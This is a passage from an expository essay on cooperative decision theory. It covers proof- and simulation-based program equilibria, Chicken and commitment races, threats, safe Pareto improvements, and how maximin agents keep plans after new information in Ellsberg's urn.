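It is not enough for the system to be free of contradictions. PA plus the false axiom that PA contains a contradiction is still consistent if PA is. But suppose an opponent searches PA for a contradiction and cooperates only if it finds one. A FairBot using the extended system can prove that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0.

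If its proof system is sound, FairBot never gets less than 1. This makes it a maximin choice for a player choosing among programs, because no program can get more than 1 from an opponent that always defects. Always defecting offers the same guarantee, but FairBot also cooperates with some opponents. If we consider only the two acts, FairBot violates maximin whenever it cooperates, because the worst outcome of cooperating is 0.

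Its weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does. FairBot gets 3 in this case and could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- in PA, that its opponent cooperates with it
- in PA+1, that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects

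PA+1 is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove, for example, that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that PA lacks such a proof depends on PA being consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 assumes it. Once the second condition holds, the first follows by the same Löbian argument as before, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot.

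The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. The payoffs to the program in each row are:

| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Worst against any program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program of this general type cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot unless it considers how its opponent treats some third program.

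LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting an opponent that always cooperates, which may seem mean, with the example of someone who has a cold and must decide whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating and putting her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. It is in effect a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks she should infect her friends in return. The argument is persuasive for a virus but less so for a trusting person. But if a player cares about her opponent, her payoffs should already reflect that.

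Maximin ranks DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot equally, because each guarantees exactly 1. PrudentBot does at least as well as the other two against every opponent in the table, but not against every possible opponent. Against a program that cooperated only with DefectBot, DefectBot would get 5 and PrudentBot would get 1. Someone choosing among unexploitable programs therefore needs some idea of which opponents the program will face.

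### A check before cooperating

Patrick LaVictoire had used a similar safeguard in an earlier, semi-formal analysis of decision theories. He wanted to write a program that behaved the way timeless decision theory was supposed to, which was Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. The program considers a range of simple agents, such as one that always defects and one that cooperates if it can deduce that its opponent will. It works out how its opponent would respond to each, and picks the one that would earn the most.

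Copying that agent immediately would be risky, because the opponent might cooperate with the simple agent but defect against the program that imitates it. LaVictoire therefore added a "sanity check", which requires the program to prove, before acting, that the opponent's response to it will give it at least as high a score as the simple agent would have got. If it cannot prove this, it falls back on an equilibrium strategy, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. When two such programs meet, each one's check depends on the other's, and Löb's theorem again ensures that both checks succeed.

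The check protects the program from exploitation, but it is stricter than the security floor. If the best simple agent would earn 3, the program rejects any response that earns it less, even one far above the floor of 1. Suppose an opponent cooperates only 99% of the time, though it would cooperate fully if it had to. Accepting this would earn LaVictoire's program 2.97, but it defects because 2.97 is less than 3. Two programs of this kind that prefer different agreements can also fail to reach any agreement, even if each would have settled for the other's preferred one.

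### Limits on proof search

No computer can run FairBot as described, because no general procedure can determine whether a statement has a proof in PA. LaVictoire and colleagues let their agents consult an imaginary oracle that knows the answer. A real program could instead search every proof up to some length k and defect if it found nothing. If k is large enough, a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs ensures that two such programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* verifies this with the proof checker Lean. The search would still be too slow to be practical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. The paper therefore proves what the programs would do without running them.

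The program keeps its maximin guarantee even when its proof search is limited. If k is too small, the program fails to find a proof and defects, which guarantees it at least 1, though it may miss a chance to cooperate.

The limit causes more trouble for programs like PrudentBot, which must sometimes prove that another program's search will fail. One example is a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, which soundness rules out. So it defects, but no proof within k symbols shows this. A proof that its search fails must also be nearly k symbols long or longer, because a few more steps would turn it into a proof that the program defects. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by moving to PA+1, but the only remedy for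 a bounded program is a higher limit on proof length.

For this reason, some outcomes are still unknown. In one of the paper's examples, a program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. The bounded FairBot will cooperate with this program only if FairBot can prove, within its budget, that the program's search for a reason to defect fails. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. The floor holds either way, because FairBot gets 3 if it finds the proof and 5 if it doesn't.

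Incomplete information about the opponent is a more serious threat. The paper also considers a version of FairBot that receives only a probability for each program it might be facing. It cooperates if the programs that provably cooperate with it have a total probability of at least α. The proofs are still correct, but the actual opponent may not be one of those programs, so this version can get 0, which puts it in much the same position as Gauthier's constrained maximiser. Its expected payoff is at least 1 if α is at least 1/3, its probabilities are accurate, and the programs it counts as cooperators do cooperate in the actual game. But the paper proves that if each player can always change what their program does without the other noticing, the only outcomes of unmixed program equilibria are the unmixed equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both players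 defect.

### Simulating instead of proving

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. If both programs try this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Each program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

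With the payoffs used here, submitting this program is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. But it is not quite unexploitable. Against DefectBot, it gets 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is

ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × 1 = 1 − ε

This is also its worst expected payoff against any opponent whose random draws are independent of its own. If ε is 1%, that payoff is 0.99, just below the security level of 1. A designer could get closer to 1 by reducing ε, but the programs would then take longer to run. Two copies need an average of (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations for each choice, which is 99 if ε is 1% and 999,999 if it is one in a million. Having the program defect with probability ε instead would keep its expected payoff from falling below 1, but two copies would then get only 1 each, because each simulated program's defection would be copied by the program simulating it.

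Simulation is easier than proof when the opponent is something like a large neural network, because anyone with the code can run it even if nobody can prove much about it. The two approaches are also compatible, as Oesterheld discusses in the podcast interview *49* (AXRP, 2026). A FairBot that simulates its opponent and one that looks for proofs will cooperate with each other.

However, a simulation shows only what a randomising opponent did once. In a game from Cooper and colleagues, the first player has $3, which she can keep or send to the second player. Money she sends doubles to $6, and he can either keep it all or return $4. Her security level is $3. Suppose her program simulates his once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. He then does best by returning $4 three times in four, which earns him $2.25 on average, compared with $2 if he always returns it. If her program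 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, he can do no better than always return it, and the two programs are in equilibrium.

Her floor is still not completely secure. If he submits a program that returns the money half the time, it passes both tests one time in four. Her program then sends $3 and gets back an average of $2, so overall she expects $2.75. More simulations reduce the risk. With ten, the most she can expect to lose is less than a cent.

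With more than two players, Oesterheld's program may never stop, because if it simulated two opponents of the same kind, each simulation could start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability that the process ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% if ε is 1%. In their improved version, each program picks a random number of rounds and gives its simulations fewer rounds, so the process ends. If the programs share a source of random numbers, this version can support every set of payoffs in which all players get more than their minimax payoffs, even those that players can produce only by coordinating their random choices.

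Without shared random numbers, an outcome can give every player more than the floor and still not be an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who would each get 10 gold pieces if they all cooperated. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. The minimax payoff is therefore at most 9, so by Tennenholtz's theorem full cooperation should be possible in equilibrium. But programs that only simulate each other, without comparing code, cannot sustain it, because a pirate can defect mainly in rounds that the others' simulations don't reach. Against the improved programs, a pirate who defects three-quarters of the time expects more than 10 however the others try to punish her.

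*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restores the wider range of equilibria with a device that simulates all the players together. Before choosing, the players watch a simulation of themselves playing the game. The simulated players have watched a simulation too, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device runs no further simulation. A player who sees a simulation cannot tell whether she is real or simulated herself. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so the folk theorems for repeated games apply. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate unless they see the other defect in a simulation. Against a constant defector, a player who follows this strategy still cooperates if the device shows her no simulation, so her expected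 payoff is 0.99, the same as that of Oesterheld's program.

The same device also makes extortion possible. Kovarik and colleagues note that one player could demand that the other keep cooperating even though he defects whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect if she refuses. Giving in is worth about 2.7 to her, well above her security level of 1, so requiring at least that level gives her no reason to refuse.

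## Testing commitments and threats

Extortion of this kind works because one player commits to a demand and the other adapts to it. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor place to study this, since defecting there both protects a player and punishes her opponent. In the game of Chicken she has to choose between the two. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
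|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver who swerves gets at least 1. She can't guarantee more by randomising, because if she swerves with probability q, her expected payoff against someone who goes straight is only q. Her security level is therefore 1, and swerving is the maximin choice.

Swerving is not a dominant option, though. If the other driver goes straight with probability s, her expected payoff is 3 − 2s from swerving and 4 − 4s from going straight, so she should go straight if s is below 1/2. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a third in which each goes straight with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 2.

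Against an exact copy of itself, an agent that considers only the outcomes in which both players make the same choice will swerve and get 3 rather than crash and get 0. The same reasoning leads it to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Difficulties arise when the opponent differs from the agent and can find out what the agent will do.

### Committing first

Suppose a driver throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. If he is responsive, meaning he makes the best reply to whatever he learns about her, he swerves and she gets 4. If he has thrown out his own wheel, they crash and both get 0. A maximin driver always swerves, so she never crashes, but anyone who knows this can go straight and leave her with 1.

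Whether a driver should commit to going straight depends on how many other drivers have committed. Suppose a proportion c have, while the rest are responsive and swerve when they meet each other. A driver who commits expects a payoff of 4(1 − c), and one who stays responsive expects 3(1 − c) + c, or 3 − 2c, so committing is better if c is below 1/2. A driver who goes by worst-case expected value commits only if c is below 1/2 in every model she takes seriously.

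The security floor offers little protection here. Two drivers who both think c is 1/4 each expect 3 from committing, well above the floor of 1, so both commit and get 0.

### Paying and refusing

Threats raise a similar problem. Suppose somebody threatens to harm an agent unless it pays. The agent loses 3 if it pays and 10 if it is harmed. Some threateners foresee how the agent will respond and make no threat if they expect it to refuse. Others make the threat anyway and carry it out if the agent refuses.

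| | Threatener who foresees refusal | Threatener who acts regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | −3 | −3 |
| Policy of refusing | 0 | −10 |

If a maximin agent considers both kinds of threatener possible, it pays, because losing 3 is better than losing 10. If it considers only the first kind possible, it refuses and loses nothing. For an agent that maximises expected payoff, the choice depends on r, the proportion of threateners who would act regardless. Refusing loses 10r on average, so it is better than paying if r is below 0.3. The security floor gives the same threshold, because paying guarantees −3 against every threatener. An agent that maximises worst-case expected value refuses only if r is below 0.3 in every model it considers.

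Besides sadists and fanatics, the second column includes threateners who wrongly expect payment and may carry out the threat when it doesn't come. If one threatener in ten acts regardless, and each of the others makes this mistake with probability e, a refusing agent suffers the harm with probability 0.1 + 0.9e. Refusing is then better only if e is below about 22%. Ismail's rule of counting only moves that benefit the opponent would exclude many of these threateners, since carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. But someone who has made a binding commitment may have to carry it out anyway.

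According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, agents that follow these theories resist simple forms of blackmail. They also have to keep resisting after a threat arrives. Threateners who foresee a refusal stay away, so a threat that does arrive probably comes from someone who will carry it out. The agent would then lose 3 by paying and 10 by refusing. An updateless agent still refuses because it gives weight to the threats that its policy prevented, and the same reasoning leads it to pay in counterfactual mugging.

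Nobody profits from threatening an agent that always refuses to give in, so in one sense nobody can exploit it. But other agents can still hurt it, and maximin does not depend on how much they would lose by doing so.

The proportion of stubborn threateners also depends on how their targets behave. If a threatener loses 2 by carrying out a threat, then threatening everyone and always following through is profitable when more than two-fifths of targets pay. Agents who pay because they fear stubborn threateners therefore make stubbornness more profitable.

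### When both players try to move first

A UDT agent is well placed to commit first in Chicken, because its policy can be to go straight whatever it observes. Its choice then comes first in the order of reasoning, though not necessarily in time. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, notes that such an agent has an advantage over responsive agents. They take its policy as given and adapt to it, so it can bully them and they cannot profitably bully it.

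Two UDT agents can't both have this advantage. Demski compares them to two people who write their decisions on slips of paper at the same time without peeking. Agents that follow other theories must also guess what their opponents will do, but they can use experience to improve their guesses. A UDT agent wants to fix its policy before consulting its experience, but also wants to know how the other agent will react to that policy.

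Real agents cannot work out all the consequences of what they know, so they have to decide how long to think before choosing a policy. In principle, choosing early does no harm, because one available policy is to think longer and decide later. But an agent will pick that policy only if its early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize how unreliable they are. Demski points out that logical induction, the best available theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs. Each agent therefore has to choose a policy, which is harder than choosing an act, with less time and knowledge.

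Demski also compares being updateless to reasoning behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. A single agent can coordinate with its possible future selves by reasoning from the beliefs they all started with. Two agents who set aside what they have learned may have started with different beliefs, and neither can check the other's starting beliefs without using the information it set aside. Demski still thinks it wise for an agent to be updateless about ordinary observations, and mainly doubts whether it should be updateless about the results of its own reasoning.

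In the discussion below Demski's post, a commenter describes a more cautious agent. It looks for the highest minimum payoff it can prove for each act, then chooses the act with the highest proven minimum. This resembles maximin, except that the agent can exclude outcomes it proves won't happen. In Chicken, the agent can always prove that swerving gives it at least 1, so if its proofs are sound, it never gets less than that. Against a copy of itself, it swerves and gets 3. It goes straight only if it can prove that the other driver will swerve.

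Another commenter replies that a human could beat this agent, however much computing power it had. The human would go straight, and the agent would predict this and swerve. The agent still gets its security level of 1, but its skill at prediction lets the human get 4.

### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what may happen when many agents see the advantage of moving first. He considers agents who look only at the consequences of their options and ignore whether someone created those options by behaving badly. He calls them bullies because they make threats whenever they expect victims to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. Each has a reason to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, although they would do better as a group if they all thought longer before committing.

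Agents who want to be fair can still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two agents who each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could hope for. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33. If A holds out for 6.67 and B for 5, their demands add up to 11.67, which is more than they have to divide. Each thinks its own demand is fair, and if neither can back down, they fight.

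Timing can cause the same trouble even without a disagreement about fairness. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and neither can immediately verify the other's commitment. Each may lock in its demand before learning that the other has too.

Kokotajlo responds to the objection that sensible agents would foresee this problem by arguing that the incentive to commit early applies before an agent has become that sensible. He also considers the objection that costly fights and brutal threats are fairly rare among people. Part of the reason may be that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program could do so by changing its own code. He is not certain that the problem is big.

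An updateless agent still has to choose whether to let its act depend on what the other player does. Doing so allows it to make the best reply, but also lets the other player steer it. Ignoring the other player reduces that risk but makes a crash more likely. The agent can't avoid this choice by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to act on, because that decision would also depend on the facts, so the other player could still influence it. An updateless agent chooses using its initial beliefs, and two agents with different initial beliefs may make choices that clash. Greater intelligence may not help much, because a cleverer agent usually faces a cleverer opponent.

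Defenders of updatelessness reply that this makes the agent sound afraid of information. They say it can learn anything safely because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so knowledge could hurt it only if someone else was willing to accept a loss to punish it for knowing something. The critics accept this account of how the agent learns, but object that its earlier self had to decide how to respond to committed opponents without knowing how common they were. The critics seem to be right about Chicken. The two drivers who estimated c at 1/4 crashed because they both committed based on a bad estimate, not because they were afraid to learn anything.

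### Giving in only some of the time

Defenders of these theories can also reply that an early commitment gains nothing if the other player refuses to reward it. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. The responder can accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 he could have had by making a fair offer, however early he committed to his demand. The responder still expects about $3.33. Her security level in this game is zero, since the proposer could have demanded everything, so she can refuse as often as she likes without falling below it.

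A driver in Chicken has to sacrifice more for the same effect. If her opponent has committed to going straight, she must go straight slightly more than a quarter of the time to bring his expected payoff below 3, which is what he would get if both swerved. Her own expected payoff is then just under 0.75, which is less than her security level, but she accepts it so that he does not gain by bullying her.

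Punishing bullies in this way may still be a good policy. Suppose a proportion m of drivers will go straight whatever she does, and the others go straight only if they expect to gain by it. If she always yields, she gets 1 against every driver. If she punishes bullies, she expects about 0.75 against the first group and 3 against the second, which is better on average as long as m is below about 8/9. A maximin driver still has to yield if her set of possible opponents includes even one of the first kind.

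The method also assumes that the players roughly agree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely thinks he deserves $6, he may see her refusals as bullying and have his own policy of punishing them. The method's supporters acknowledge that they don't know how to turn it into a general theory of how to choose.

### Agreements with a fallback

Players who submit programs can try to settle matters before they act. Each program checks whether the other accepts a joint agreement, in this case that both will swerve. If so, it does its part, and otherwise it falls back on a default. The designer's main decision is which default to use:

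| Default | Most the other player can get by staying out | Worst expected payoff against any program |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 4 | 1 |
| Go straight | 1 | 0 |
| Go straight a quarter of the time | 3 | 0.75 |

Joining the agreement yields a payoff of 3. If the default is to swerve, the program always reaches its security level, but the other player can do better than joining by submitting a program that always goes straight. If the default is to go straight, nobody gains by staying out, but the program crashes into anyone who has committed to going straight. With the mixed default, the other player has no reason to stay out, and the program's payoff falls at most 0.25 below its security level.

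No default achieves both aims. To guarantee 1, a program must swerve whenever it meets an opponent who always goes straight, which gives that opponent 4. The two aims did not conflict for CliqueBot and FairBot in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting guaranteed them 1 and also limited a defector to 1.

The default also matters when two cooperative programs propose different agreements. They crash if their default is to go straight, but each still gets about 2.6 on average if their default is to go straight a quarter of the time.

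### Safe Pareto improvements

Drivers who each expect the other to yield may not agree to anything, even a fair lottery over who swerves, because the lottery is worth 2.5 to each of them and each thinks she will get 4 without it. Researchers have therefore looked for agreements that both sides can accept without settling who would have won. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider players who leave a game to representatives whose judgement they trust. The players look for new instructions that are sure to bring a Pareto improvement on whatever the representatives would otherwise have done. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) illustrate the idea with two parties who would go to war over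 territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the territory with its probability of winning the war.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives him more, but an agreement can use this option.

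The drivers each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their words together. A binding agreement then turns the pair of words into real acts and payments, so that wherever the original game would have paid a driver v, she now gets

0.5v + 2.5

If only the first driver writes "dare", for example, the second driver concedes and she pays him 3. They end up with 5 and 3, instead of the 5 and 1 they would have got in the original game. If both write "dare", each loses 2 instead of 9. Rescaling a driver's payoffs like this doesn't change which option is better for her, so the drivers should write whatever they would have done in the original game, and neither is worse off however they would have played it.

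The improvement is safe only relative to the original game. Each driver could have guaranteed herself 1 by swerving, and −2 is well below that.

In the Chicken game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this method achieves nothing. In each of the three outcomes without a crash, one driver can gain only if the other loses, so a safe improvement has to leave those payoffs alone. The only rescaling that does so also leaves the crash payoff of 0 unchanged. Payments between the drivers don't help either. Their combined payoff is highest when both swerve and get 3 each, so a safe improvement has to keep those payoffs at 3. Each driver has payoffs both above and below 3, so any rescaling that kept 3 fixed and changed the rest would lower at least one of them.

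Sauerberg and Oesterheld find a way round this by bringing in an outsider. The drivers agree that both will really swerve, which gives them 6 to share, and they use the written words only to divide it. Each driver receives what she would have got in the original game if both had done what they wrote. The outsider gets the remainder, which is nothing if both write "swerve", 1 if only one does, and 6 if neither does. If the outsider expects each driver to write "dare" half the time, the right to the remainder is worth 2. The drivers sell the outsider this right beforehand for 2 and take 1 each.

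Each driver now expects 3, compared with 2 in the original game. If both write "dare", each still has the 1 from the sale, which happens to equal the security level. An outsider who thought this outcome less likely would probably pay less, and the drivers could then fall below their security level. The scheme also works only if the sale doesn't affect what the drivers write, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding the price until afterwards.

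DiGiovanni and colleagues give a more definite guarantee. They consider players who do have probabilistic beliefs and who submit programs that can renegotiate. When two such programs meet, they compute the outcome that their default strategies would produce. Each program then specifies a set of acceptable outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the default outcome. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults.

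DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that each player should be willing to accept at least

uᵢ* = min over a in E of uᵢ(a)

where E contains every efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on for one player without hurting another. This is the payoff a player gets in the efficient outcome that is worst for her. If both players are willing to accept it, both get at least that much. They lose nothing by being willing, provided they are certain that nobody will punish them for it, which is the main assumption behind the result.

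The guarantee can be equal to the security level, or above or below it:

| Game | Security level | Guarantee from renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the efficient outcomes include one where a lone cooperator gets 0, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any payoff. Renegotiation still leaves nobody worse off than under the defaults, so two programs that defect by default each get at least 1.

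In Chicken, the guarantee depends on both programs using renegotiation. Against a program that always goes straight, a renegotiating program plays its default, and gets 0 if that default is also to go straight. It is certain to get its security level only if its default guarantees that payoff.

Renegotiation could also make drivers bolder. If both expect a crash to turn into an agreement worth 1 each, going straight is at least as good as swerving when the other driver goes straight, and better when the other driver swerves. Two drivers who would otherwise have swerved and got 3 each may both go straight and get only 1 each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's written game avoids this problem by preserving the original incentives.

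Both methods also have to be in place before the players make commitments that rule out using them. DiGiovanni (2026) acknowledges in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a forum version of the Center's agenda, that AI systems or their overseers might lock in such commitments first. A mandatory waiting period before commitments become binding would give players time to notice a conflict and withdraw, though they might then compete to be the one who doesn't withdraw.

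## Keeping a maximin plan after new information

A player who commits to a plan may want to abandon it when she learns more. If she has a single probability model, this happens only in special cases, such as when someone predicts or copies her. Otherwise, the plan that looked best at the start still looks best after she updates her probabilities on the new evidence by Bayes' rule. If she instead chooses by worst-case expected value, she can want to abandon her plan even when no other player is involved.

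### A bet on Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. When people can bet on either red or black, many choose red. When both bets also win on yellow, many choose black. The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the reverse, so no single set of probabilities explains both. Worst-case expected value does, as these figures for a prize of 1 show:

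| The bet wins on | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider an agent who makes such choices in stages. Suppose she wins 1 if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, she learns only that it isn't yellow, then bets on red or black for a prize of 1. In all her models, red has probability 1/3, black has probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − b. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is worth 2/3 under every model, because she wins unless the ball is red. Planning to bet on red is worth 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3. She therefore plans to bet on black.

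She then hears that the ball is not yellow and updates each model separately. The probability of black becomes

b / (1/3 + b)

which ranges from 0 to 2/3, so the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. Red now guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3 and black guarantees nothing. She abandons her plan and bets on red, even though she made the plan for exactly this situation.

The plan looked good because the yellow prize hedged the bet on black. The fewer black balls there are, the more yellow ones there must be. Once she rules out yellow, her updated models no longer include the prize that would have made up for a shortage of black balls.

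Tossing a coin reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. After the news, using a fair coin to choose between red and black guarantees her 1/2, so she prefers that to either bet. But a plan to toss the coin guarantees only 1/2, compared with 2/3 for a plan to stick to black.

The difference would matter a lot if someone hostile filled the urn after reading her decision rule. If he saw that she would switch to red, he would put in 60 black balls, and she would win one time in three. If she sticks to black, she wins two times in three no matter how he fills it.

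### What changing her mind costs

Suppose an agent can't randomise and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. She can have a free bet that wins on red or yellow, or pay 0.01 for a bet that wins on yellow and on either red or black, which she chooses later. She pays, because she plans to choose black. If she then learns that the ball isn't yellow, she switches to red. Whatever the colour of the ball, she ends up with 0.01 less than the free bet would have given her.

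If she does foresee the switch, she may prefer not to hear the news. Betting on black without hearing it guarantees her 2/3, but if she hears it she will bet on red, and that plan guarantees only 1/3. She would pay up to 1/3 to avoid hearing it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that a statistician who refused to look at available data should be embarrassed. They count a choice as rational only if the person who made it would not regret it after someone explained the analysis to her. They think Ellsberg's choices fail this test.

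Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that such results reflect a trade-off between information and commitment. Betting without the news also binds the agent to the bet she now prefers. If she could commit to a plan with or without the news, the news could never hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it.

In one of his examples, the news is useful if the agent can commit in advance to how she will respond. She must choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins only on black. Without the news, she can guarantee 1/3. If she could commit before hearing whether the ball was yellow, she would plan to take the first bet if it was and the second if it wasn't. She would then win on black or yellow, which guarantees 2/3. Without a commitment, she would take the first bet in both cases and gain nothing from the news.

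Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker can sensibly flush away her cigarettes, because reasoning won't remove the craving. But they think an agent constructs her own way of handling uncertainty and can change it if she dislikes its consequences. Siniscalchi sees no useful distinction between the craving and the agent's way of handling uncertainty, and argues that an agent who has reconsidered her preferences and kept them has nothing to be ashamed of. He may be right about people, but the comparison with smoking is weaker for an agent that can rewrite its own decision rule, because it could change how it updates instead of avoiding information.

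### Three ways to keep the plan

The simplest repair is to keep counting the branch that did not occur. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent scores each bet by

min over P in C of [ P(yellow) × 1 + P(not yellow) × P(bet wins | not yellow) ]

where C is her original set of models. For black, the first term is 2/3 − b and the second is b, so the total is 2/3 under every model. For red, the second term is 1/3, so the total is 1 − b and could be as low as 1/3. She sticks to black.

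This calculation keeps two things that ordinary updating discards: the expected payoff from the yellow branch and the probability of the news under each model. The infra-Bayesian framework, a theory of learning with sets of models, keeps track of both. An agent with a single model could ignore them here, because adding the same amount to the value of both bets, or multiplying both values by the same positive number, never changes which bet is better. With several models, these numbers differ between models and so affect which model is the worst case. The agent accepts that the ball isn't yellow but is updateless in the sense that she chooses as though she were still picking a policy for the whole problem.

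Epstein and Schneider (2003) instead restrict which sets of models an agent may use, so that updating each model separately never upsets her plan. They require the set to be rectangular. Suppose P and Q are both in the set and the agent may learn that E is true. The set must then also include models that take the probability of E from P and the probabilities within E from Q:

R(ω) = P(E) × Q(ω | E), for each state ω in E

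and likewise for whatever else she might have learned instead. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the set of models for Ellsberg's urn fails this test. Let P be the model with no black balls, in which "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3. Let Q be the model with no yellow balls, in which a third of the balls that aren't yellow are red. R then gives red a probability of 1/9, but every model in the set gives it 1/3.

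The agent could add all the missing combinations to her set. The set would then include a model in which every ball is red, so planning black would guarantee nothing, while planning red would still guarantee 1/3. She would plan red from the start and keep to that plan. This makes her consistent, but it halves her guarantee and requires her to ignore that exactly 30 balls are red.

For some kinds of news, the original set of models is already rectangular. This is true if the agent will learn only whether the ball is red, because all the models agree on the probability of each answer. According to *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Epstein and Schneider had to limit the kinds of news they considered, because their strong notion of consistency would otherwise have reduced the theory to expected utility. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should tell an agent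 what to do with whatever she learns, and there is nothing unusual about learning that a ball isn't yellow.

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) avoids this restriction. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of her models, chosen so that her original plan remains best. In the urn, she could drop every model with fewer than 15 black balls. Black and red would then each guarantee 1/3, and dropping slightly more models would make black better. If she could also toss a coin, she would have to drop every model with fewer than 30 black balls to keep black among her best options. She drops these models to preserve her plan, although the news is also less likely under them. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to choose red and could have kept every model.

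### Prizes the agent can no longer win

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it is irrational to protect a plan like this. Suppose the agent must pay 0.3 before the draw if she wants the yellow prize. Planning black with the prize guarantees 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37, while planning red without it guarantees 1/3, so she pays and bets on black if the ball isn't yellow. At a price of 0.4, she would have kept her money and bet on red. Either way, she hears the same news and faces the same two bets, and any money she has spent is gone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision, which economics teachers warn their students against.

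Siniscalchi answers that the cost only determines whether she buys the prize. Even if the prize were free, her bet would depend on whether she had it. He is still uneasy about Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, for a different reason. Suppose the agent knows that the urn contains at most 30 black balls. With the yellow prize, planning red and planning black both guarantee 2/3. If she plans black, one of their rules makes her drop every model except the one with exactly 30 black balls, so after the news she is certain that red and black are equally likely. Without the yellow prize, she would plan red and keep every model. The same news would therefore settle her doubts about the urn in the first case but not the second, which Siniscalchi considers a serious drawback of requiring consistency.

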